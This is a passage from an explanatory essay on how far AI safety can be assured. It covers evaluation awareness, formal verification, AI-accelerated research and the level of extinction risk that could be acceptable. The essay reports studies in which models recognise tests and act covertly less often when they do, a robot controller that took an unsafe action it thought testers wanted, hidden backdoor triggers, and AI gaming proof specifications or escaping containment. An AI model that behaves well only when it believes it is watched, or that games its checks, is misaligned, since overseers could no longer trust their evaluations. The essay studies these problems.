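From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to detect tests, but an AI system can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

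In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that they had tried to train two OpenAI models not to covertly break rules or withhold information. The models learned to consult a short set of principles before acting. Across more than 180 test settings that differed from the training, one model, o3, acted covertly 0.4% of the time, down from 13% before the training. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers added such remarks to the reasoning, the models acted covertly less often, and when the researchers removed them, the models did so more often. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, and that part would not carry over to ordinary use.

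Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

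Some of this ability to recognize tests is shallow. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 smaller, downloadable models, and only 24 did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied a prompt's format separately from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had seemed able to recognize tests were reacting mainly to the layout of exam questions.

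A model that recognises a test need not behave differently in it. The evidence on that point is mixed:

- *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them.
- Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests. On average the models complied with 18% of them, but with only 13% when the prompt mentioned a grader. They complied with 12% when the prompt described the situation as real, so a reminder of real consequences had about the same effect as a reminder of the test.
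- *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. One of them acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, yet suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. In one episode the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to go ahead, and did the unsafe thing.

Testers usually read a model's reasoning to detect whether it suspects it is being tested, so they miss suspicions the model doesn't mention. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by Britain's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, while the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 had mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. Anyone who had read only their reasoning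 would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent test prompts differently from ordinary prompts. Finding a difference between two groups of prompts is easier than showing whether a model recognised one particular test. Donnelly and colleagues tried several methods of showing the latter, and none was consistently better than chance.

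Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose developers think a system is 90% likely to be safe, 9% likely to have a fault that tests would reveal, and 1% likely to have a fault that appears only outside tests. If it passes every test, they can rule out the fault that tests would reveal. The chance that it is safe is then

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 98.9%

and the chance of the hidden fault has gone up slightly, from 1% to 1.1%. A million more tests of the same kind would not change either figure. Navaie warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. In this example it is, but very weak evidence, and the pass is still good news on the whole.

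Further testing still helps if the system sometimes mistakes a test for real use. If it does so in one test in ten, 10,000 clean runs provide about as much evidence as 1,000, and by the rule of three its failure rate in use could be as high as 1 in 333 instead of 1 in 3,333. Developers can raise that share by making tests more realistic, as researchers did when they tested Volkswagens on the road. OpenAI has tried taking real conversations, deleting the last reply and having a new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remain in such conversations and affect whether other models take them for tests, even after nine messages have been replaced.

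Evaluation awareness is a real difference from most earlier technologies, and it has already been observed. Tests still have value, but OpenAI now cautions in Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the absence of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, references to being evaluated were much more common in Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's.

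### Training without a theory

Engineers could trust a bridge beyond the loads it had carried because they had a theory of bridges, but AI developers have no such theory of what training produces. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers. During training, a program has the model attempt a task, scores the result, and adjusts the numbers slightly in whatever direction would have raised the score, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows, and nobody can work out those rules in any detail from the numbers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that engineers design how the system learns, but what it learns is so complex and opaque that they struggle to rule out unseen intentions.

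Different rules can earn a model the same score in training. A model that people reward for good answers might learn to be accurate, or it might learn to give answers that people like. Both rules would lead to the same behavior wherever graders could spot every mistake, but the behavior would differ on questions too hard for the graders.

But people have often used things they could not explain. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of them in 1824. Doctors still give lithium and general anaesthetics without fully knowing how they work. Researchers also understand AI training in some respects. They can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they make it larger and give it more data, though they cannot predict in the same way whether it will be honest.

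This reply is convincing for technologies that people can test thoroughly. Doctors could use lithium without a theory of how it works because they had decades of experience with patients. The physicists who considered whether a bomb might ignite the air could not run the experiment safely, but they had a well-supported theory of how hot gas loses energy. Developers of an AGI might have neither reliable experience nor a well-supported theory if the AGI recognised its tests or if its first serious failure was fatal.

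### When AI does the research

The time available for testing depends on how quickly new systems arrive. Bengio argues that an AI system as good as the best AI researchers would greatly speed up research, because its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies around the clock. He thinks AI might then go from human level to far beyond it within months.

In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as a book, the economist Robin Hanson compared self-improving AI to the work of Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California. In the 1960s the laboratory set out to build computer tools that would help its staff build better tools. It produced the mouse and early forms of hypertext and shared editing, which it demonstrated publicly in 1968. But the team did not gain a large lead over everyone else, because better tools for editing text speed up only a small part of an inventor's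 work. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had not changed the inventors' brains, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would also improve its ability to make further improvements.

Hanson's point about small parts can be put in figures. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a research project a hundred times faster, while the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The project then takes

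0.20 + (0.80 / 100) = 0.208

of its former time, so it is about 4.8 times faster and not a hundred times. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bottlenecks of this kind. But if a developer used to produce a new generation of models every year, it would now produce one every two and a half months, and a safety review that took three months would end after the next generation had appeared. Inspection could fall behind even without the explosion that Yudkowsky expects.

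A safety review would fall behind only if the developer went ahead without waiting for it. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required its strongest models to pass alignment tests before its staff may use them, so a slow review would delay the model. Whether developers will keep such rules when a competitor is close behind depends more on companies and governments than on technology. Developers could also use AI to speed up reviews, but then they would need grounds for trusting the AI.

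### People who never agreed

Unlike the volunteers who consented to take TGN1412, most people have never been asked about AGI. Bengio describes the danger as an externality, an economist's term for harm to people outside the decision. He compares AI companies with the sellers of fossil fuels and thalidomide, who found it profitable to ignore harm to others. He adds that when the uncertainty is so large, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time.

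One reply is that no large technology has ever had everyone's consent. Pedestrians do not agree to share the street with cars, and people who live under a flight path do not approve the aircraft, because governments decide for them. Delay also harms people who have no say, such as patients who would have lived if an AGI had found a cure sooner. This was one of Goertzel's concerns.

Governments can speak only for their own citizens, but an AGI built in one country might endanger all the others. Nuclear weapons tests raised the same problem when fallout from the American Castle Bravo test reached a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, partly because of such fallout. Courts can also order a careless company to compensate the people it injures, which gives companies a reason to take care, but after an extinction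 there would be nobody to compensate. Both problems weaken an AI developer's claim to decide alone how accurate a test of its system must be, though they don't make the test less accurate.

### Strong evidence for not worrying

Bengio argues that, with so much at stake, people who see no special danger should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He finds that many of their arguments are intuitions without a chain of reasoning. He therefore puts the burden of proof on the optimists, while Goertzel put it on the other side in 2010.

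A demand like Bengio's is reasonable only if there is already a fair case for danger, since otherwise it would also apply to harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Bengio thinks this case exists because nobody knows how to make a system smarter than people behave as its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody needs to know this yet, because such a system would gain power slowly and under supervision. Their essay gives a chain of reasoning, so Bengio's complaint about intuitions does not apply to it. But the reasoning leads to a forecast about how institutions will behave, and such a forecast is hard to support with very strong evidence.

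The pessimists depend on forecasts too. In a Lawfare review, Kraus lists three questions he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky's position now has little to do with proof. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks current techniques do not come close even to that. His case depends on the prediction that disaster is nearly certain, so it is much weaker for anyone who doubts that prediction.

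Even people who doubt Yudkowsky and Soares may have reason for concern. Suppose someone gives them a 10% chance of being right on each of Kraus's three questions, treats the answers as independent, and thinks disaster would follow only if they were right on all three. That person would put the risk at one in 1,000, more than 300 times the three-in-a-million limit that Compton reportedly set for the Trinity test. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because no record of past cases supports the figures. They would prefer governments to reduce the uncertainty and invest in defences that limit damage from many kinds of failure, such as better computer security. Those defences would be useful whoever is right about AGI, but they could not make up for a failure that left nobody to run them.

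## Could the safety of AGI be proved?

Nobody can currently prove that an AGI would be safe, and researchers disagree about whether anyone ever could. Researchers can prove some properties of small programs, simple neural networks and some of the equipment that an AGI might misuse. Extending such proofs from a program to its effects on people is harder.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that once AI systems are dangerous enough, their developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee has three parts:

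- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

The calculations for the Millennium Bridge had similar parts, with a model of the bridge and its crowd and a limit on how far the deck might move. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give:

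| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | People judge outcomes by intuition | A formal statement of everything people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also use cryptography to hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a model, so that testers would be very unlikely to find it. And test results apply to later use only if it resembles the tests.

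These are good reasons to want more than tests, but a world model also depends on observation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Where nobody can predict what people will do, the model can include everything they might do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in each case.

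A guarantee also weakens with time if the model might be wrong. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, this is about 90% for 100,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving some systems for a limited period, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

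Their answer to people who think the world is too complex to model is less convincing. They say that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier's model must cover every plan an attacker might try.

### A machine that refuses dangerous DNA

A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA molecules from a customer's sequence of the four letters A, C, G and T. Suppose the machine must never make a 50-letter stretch that appears in a list of dangerous genomes. There are 4^50, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible stretches of that length, far too many to test.

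The proof, however, is easy. The machine's program compares each 50-letter stretch of an order with the list, starting at the first letter and moving along one letter at a time, and refuses the order if it finds a match. After k comparisons without a match, none of the first k stretches is on the list. This is true after the first comparison, and each further comparison without a match extends it by one stretch. An order of L letters contains L − 49 stretches, so if the program reaches the end, it has checked them all and found none on the list.

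The proof is about letters, but the customer receives a molecule. The world model must therefore include the assumptions that the machine makes nothing without the program's approval and that what it makes matches the order. Machines sometimes add a wrong letter, so engineers would have to measure how often this happens. They would also have to consider tampering, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that detects it and erases the secret keys the hardware needs to work.

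The specification is harder. A list leaves out pathogens that nobody has discovered or designed yet. The rule could instead allow only sequences known to be harmless, but then the machine would reject many new medicines. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which the system would reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical, accept sequences good for health, and keep the risk of harmful uses below a set limit.

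That specification needs a world model relating the structure of molecules to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the state of human cells, which scientists have to observe. The verifier can't start until this model exists. If the model is itself a large neural network, the verifier must also prove properties of that network.

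### "The only path"

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a stronger claim, that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Both later helped write the 2024 proposal.

The argument is that a small, simple program can check a proof, even though finding the proof may take great intelligence. However intelligent an AGI is, it cannot prove a false theorem. People could therefore have an untrusted AGI design a program, require it to prove that the program meets their specification, and run the program only if the proof passes the check.

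Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this check into equipment. Computer chips would run only programs with a proof of safety, and drones and DNA machines would not operate without one. The two would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They expect that the powerful systems people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with proofs attached.

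The claim that only proof can give a guarantee is nearly true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. The more substantial claim is that hostile AGIs will very probably find and exploit the weaknesses of any system without a proof. That is plausible for software, where an attacker needs to find only one mistake. But it does not show that a proof about software would protect people from attacks on whatever the specification left out.

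Tegmark and Omohundro also compare their plan to drug approval, in which a company must "prove" to the FDA's experts that a drug meets safety standards. This is proof only in the legal sense, so the comparison supports putting the burden of proof on developers but isn't a precedent for demanding a mathematical proof.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that no proof of safety would protect people from the most serious AI threats in the near term. Proofs work on symbols, and he knew of no engineered system whose makers had proved how it would behave in the physical world.

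One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal mistakes would not make the landing software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

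He also doubts that anyone can build an adequate model of the world. He says scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Harm is also difficult to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a rule against false statements would not stop an AI system from misinforming them. To determine whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people, the model might also need to predict who will repeat it and to whom.

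Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state of the world, which scientists call initial conditions. Dickson points out that Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would still need correcting by hand.

The demand for a full simulation is too strong. A commenter on Dickson's post objected that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make particular pathogens. A screening program can block the synthesis of smallpox without predicting the course of the illness. But Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed the broad version, and Dickson's objection to that is strong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proving DNA safe would take something like "a thousand years of progress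 in microbiology". He favoured using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable simplified models for their fields. Other commenters disputed how well those models follow from the theory. One pointed out that physicists who had never seen water freeze could not work out the details from quantum theory alone. Neither side's view of physics settles the matter for biology, where the missing knowledge is mostly about cells and bodies.

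Omohundro's better example was the world's roughly five million bridges. Engineers design them using established rules, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. He proposed writing the rules in a formal language so that a computer could prove that a design follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer.

Such a proof would be useful, but it would only show that the rules were followed. A proof that the Millennium Bridge followed the usual rules would not have stopped it swaying. Another commenter raised the more serious problem that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still build in a fatal weakness, and an AGI with bad aims would be such a designer.

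Omohundro agreed that today's engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries, and said people therefore needed stronger proofs. He also narrowed his aims, saying that he and Tegmark were mainly proposing "mundane" uses of proof, such as software without security holes and hardware that attackers can't exploit, and that deciding which DNA is safe was not one of the easy first tasks. In their 2023 paper, however, the two had imagined AI that would design only molecules that were provably safe for humans.

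The narrower plan is much more credible, but it protects people only from attacks that pass through the protected equipment. One commenter said an AGI might build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge" and said his long-term plan required all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. That would require governments to agree, in addition to the mathematical work.

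### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people think it is mathematically impossible to prove that AGI is safe. They often cite a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program will ever print the word LAUNCH. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints LAUNCH. Q prints LAUNCH exactly when P finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the LAUNCH procedure is impossible too.

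The theorem rules out a method that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe, but it allows one that sometimes reaches no verdict. A regulator who rejects every program without a verdict will turn away some safe programs but will never approve a dangerous one by mistake. Designers can also write programs so that a proof is easy to find, as the seL4 team did for its kernel. Omohundro made the same point, noting that his plan needs proofs only about systems that people design for verification.

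The theorem doesn't apply to a neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of limited size, because someone could in principle try every input. This is impractical for a model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, which has about 10^4,699 possible inputs. The theorem becomes relevant again if an AGI can write and run programs of any length, because nobody could then count on being able to determine what all of those programs will do.

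Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses limits of this kind to argue that complete control of AI is unattainable. But she defines complete control as both predicting everything an AI does and making it meet every safety requirement, and a system can meet its safety requirements without being fully predictable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel's doubts about provably safe AGI and goes further, claiming that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. That may be true of AGI, but Rice's theorem does not show it.

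### Proofs about trained networks

Researchers have proved properties of trained neural networks since at least the 2010s. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University studied 45 small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each had 300 artificial neurons, units that output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. Because each neuron can behave in two ways, a network has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of behaviours. Their program, Reluplex, avoided examining most of these. It proved, for example, that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching within a certain range of distances, the networks tested never output "no conflict".

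Those proofs cover every combination of readings in the stated range. They assume the readings are right, so they would not protect an aircraft with a faulty sensor.

Later programs can prove simple properties of much larger networks. In 2022 an annual competition for such programs included an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. The programs had to prove that very small changes to a particular picture could not change the network's label for it, and they succeeded in some cases. Such a proof is much weaker than a proof that the network recognises pedestrians. Today's leading language models are probably more than a thousand times larger, and the properties people most want from them, such as honesty, have no agreed formal definition.

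Another approach uses an understanding of how a network works to shorten the proof. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 tiny networks, similar to language models, that were trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The same year a group including Tegmark tried to translate small networks into ordinary computer code and succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to do something similar for AGI on a much larger scale. However, a programmer could already have solved most of these tasks directly, whereas people use large neural networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

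In December 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois described BEAVER, a program that proves limits on how often a language model will break a rule when it answers a given prompt. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so BEAVER can follow the most likely answers and add up their probabilities. If answers totalling 70% obey the rule and answers totalling 5% break it, the true chance of a violation is between 5% and 30%. The method works on models with billions of parameters because it requires running the model but not understanding how it works. But each result holds only for one prompt, so it doesn't cover other prompts that an attacker might invent.

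For neural networks that control machines, some researchers look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. To show that a controller keeps a power grid stable, for instance, they look for a quantity that is zero when the grid is in its proper state, positive otherwise, and always falling until the grid gets there. They can train a second neural network to compute this quantity, then check that it falls from every starting point, though this still requires a model of the grid. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann calls this approach a promising alternative where an ordinary proof may be out of reach.

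### A programme changes direction

Safeguarded AI is the largest test so far of whether governments can turn these ideas into working tools. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious science, began the programme in 2024. The original plan closely followed the guaranteed safe approach. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

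ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. Ammann, who directs the programme and co-wrote the 2024 proposal, gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA no longer counts on having the time and agreement that its first plan needed, but neither reason shows that gatekeepers can't work.

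Under the new plan, large numbers of AI agents would write models, specifications and proofs together, while a small human team directs and checks them. ARIA will first apply this to cybersecurity, and later perhaps to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects its most important uses, if it succeeds, to come afterwards.

### When AI writes the proof

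Proofs that took little labour would remove one of the main obstacles to verified software, since a project like seL4 takes years of work. Ammann notes that the work of proving has scaled badly with the size of the system, and she expects AI to change this. Progress in mathematics gives her expectation some support. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI systems proved 56.5% of the theorems in one formal collection in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. However, most theorems in such a collection come with exact statements, while software developers have to write their own exact statements of what to prove.

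AI also makes verification more urgent, because it writes code faster than people can review it. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The program is nearly twice as long as the original seL4 kernel. If AI could write the proof as quickly as the code, much of the remaining work would be deciding what to prove.

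People can't safely leave that decision to the AI. To get its code to pass, an AI system might propose a specification that is too weak, or exploit a bug in the verification tools like the ones Fonseca and colleagues found. The checker must therefore be small and well tested, and people must read the specification. Ammann wants tools that show people hidden assumptions and examples where a specification gives the wrong answer. She says it is an open question how much the method still depends on the AI being reliable and well aligned.

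### What current methods can assure

In 2025 an international group of researchers judged that current methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI models would behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and that further work may make it practical for AI.

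*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) repeated the judgement and added that such methods were not yet common or practical for frontier systems. Its steering committee included Bengio, Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the 2024 proposal, so hostility to proof can't explain the judgement.

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus also describe narrower uses of proof, such as verifying code that AI writes or the software meant to contain an AI system. A proof that the containment software has no security holes would make it harder for an AGI to escape, but it would not cover what the AGI might persuade its operators to do.

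## How much evidence should a risk to everyone require?

How much evidence people should require before taking a risk depends on what they would lose by going ahead if they were wrong about it, and by waiting. A technology that could kill everyone therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety than one that could kill a few people. But delaying AGI may also lead to deaths. Even if a year's delay led to as many deaths as now occur in a year from all causes, it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

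### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner said we would want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also thought it would be instructive to find out how much evidence the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before concluding that a bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

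Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Let p be the chance that a product is dangerous, L the loss from using it if it is dangerous, and B the benefit lost by holding it back if it is safe. Using it has the smaller expected loss if p × L is less than (1 − p) × B, which means

p < B / (B + L)

If using a dangerous product is exactly as bad as holding back a safe one, any risk below 50% is acceptable. If it is 999 times worse, the risk must be below one in 1,000.

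Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decision to others. On this view, AI researchers would estimate the risk and governments would decide whether to take it. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements also affect the estimates. In her main example, from research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone who most feared missing a danger could count the doubtful cases, and someone who most feared needless regulation could leave them out. People who test AI systems have to make similar choices about whether an ambiguous action counts as a dangerous failure. If they all work for the developer, those choices will shape the estimate before any government sees it.

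### When a year's delay is worth it

A simple rule for deciding whether to wait is to delay if

(fall in the risk) × (loss if disaster happens) > cost of the delay

About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. The assumption most favourable to haste is that AGI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, and it would be worth it if the risk of extinction fell by more than

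60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0073

or about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk started at 20% and safety research cut it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting would remove two percentage points, well over the minimum. Waiting would remain worthwhile for about ten years, until the risk was about 7%. After that, each further year would remove too little.

The rule depends on how fast the risk falls, not directly on how large it is. If the risk were 50% and waiting did not reduce it, a delay would save nobody. People would then have to decide whether to build AGI at all.

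The 0.7 figure is probably too high, because AGI would not prevent every death immediately. If it prevented a tenth of them, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.07 percentage points. Counting future people lowers the figure much further. The mathematician Olle Häggström cites an estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. With that many lives at stake, a year's delay in which 60 million people died would be justified if it cut the risk by six in a billion.

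But a delay also leaves future people exposed to other causes of extinction, such as engineered diseases, that AGI might help prevent. If those causes carry a combined extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year and AGI would eliminate it, waiting has to cut AGI's own risk by about 0.1 percentage points a year to avoid raising the overall risk. Binder (2021) weighed these two kinds of risk in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

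Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers appeals to future people "an impractical detour", since the people now alive are reason enough for concern. He takes a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone very seriously, as it amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. But he is wary of letting expected-death calculations decide the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions, such as that it is wrong to cross a street if the number of future people is large enough.

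### Surgery or Russian roulette?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more inclined to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. That comparison appears again in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), which reports a warning by Stuart Russell.

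Bostrom counts only people now alive, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching, and it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. It also treats a year of life as equally valuable however many a person already has. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and some of his other models allow for this.

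He then asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which the risk falls. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch at a risk of about 19%. If the risk started at 20%, they would wait about eight months.

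However, Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during the wait. Its annual death rate of 1/40 means about 200 million deaths in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. In reality, most deaths are among the old, so people can have 40 years left on average even though far fewer than one in 40 die this year. With the actual death rate, the launch threshold falls from 19% to about 6%, though it would rise again as the people now alive grew older. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait would then take most of a decade.

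In more detailed models, Bostrom often finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers could learn most from the finished system. That plan requires a developer with a large enough lead to pause, and he says the current lead is a few months at most.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper in support of speed, although its calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he warned that he had left out other important factors and a planned analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction.

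### What wealth is worth

AGI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models how much risk of extinction that would justify. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same benefit, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the last, and even infinite wealth has a limited value.

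| γ | Highest acceptable risk with faster growth only | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 3, infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 2.6%. Jones finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing, because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth. In his model, then, the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on AI helping people live longer. He assumes that halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

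Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk. His model leaves out waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of the best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was the best choice in cases where it had not been before.

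### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is meant for decisions where nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, more than 170 governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. In 1998, a group of scientists and campaigners meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

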